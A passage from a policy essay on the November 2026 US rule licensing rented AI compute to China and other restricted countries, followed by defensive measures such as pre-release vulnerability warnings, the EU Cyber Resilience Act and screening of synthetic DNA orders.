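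The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or any of about twenty other restricted countries. A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

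The rule adds up data centres that share work and traces a customer's ownership to its ultimate parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier must assume the worst. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also generally need a licence, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. That earlier rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights, but it exempted published ones and the government never enforced it.

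The new rule may delay the next Chinese flagship models, but it does not affect weights that are already public. A cluster just below the limit has enough memory for about 40 compressed copies of K3.1 Pro, and fine-tuning a small model takes only a few chips.

### On the defenders' side

Some measures work no matter which model an attacker has. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A government could require developers to give such warnings before releasing any model with strong hacking abilities, and could help hospitals, towns and small companies that lack the staff to act on them.

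The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses part of the patching problem. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. Makers of software and connected devices will then have to handle security flaws and supply updates throughout a product's support period, but the Act cannot make owners of old servers install those updates.

In biology, such a measure may work best when someone buys materials. The American AI Action Plan calls for federally funded institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. A check like this could stop an order whether the buyer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. But buyers without federal funding might still be able to use suppliers that don't screen.
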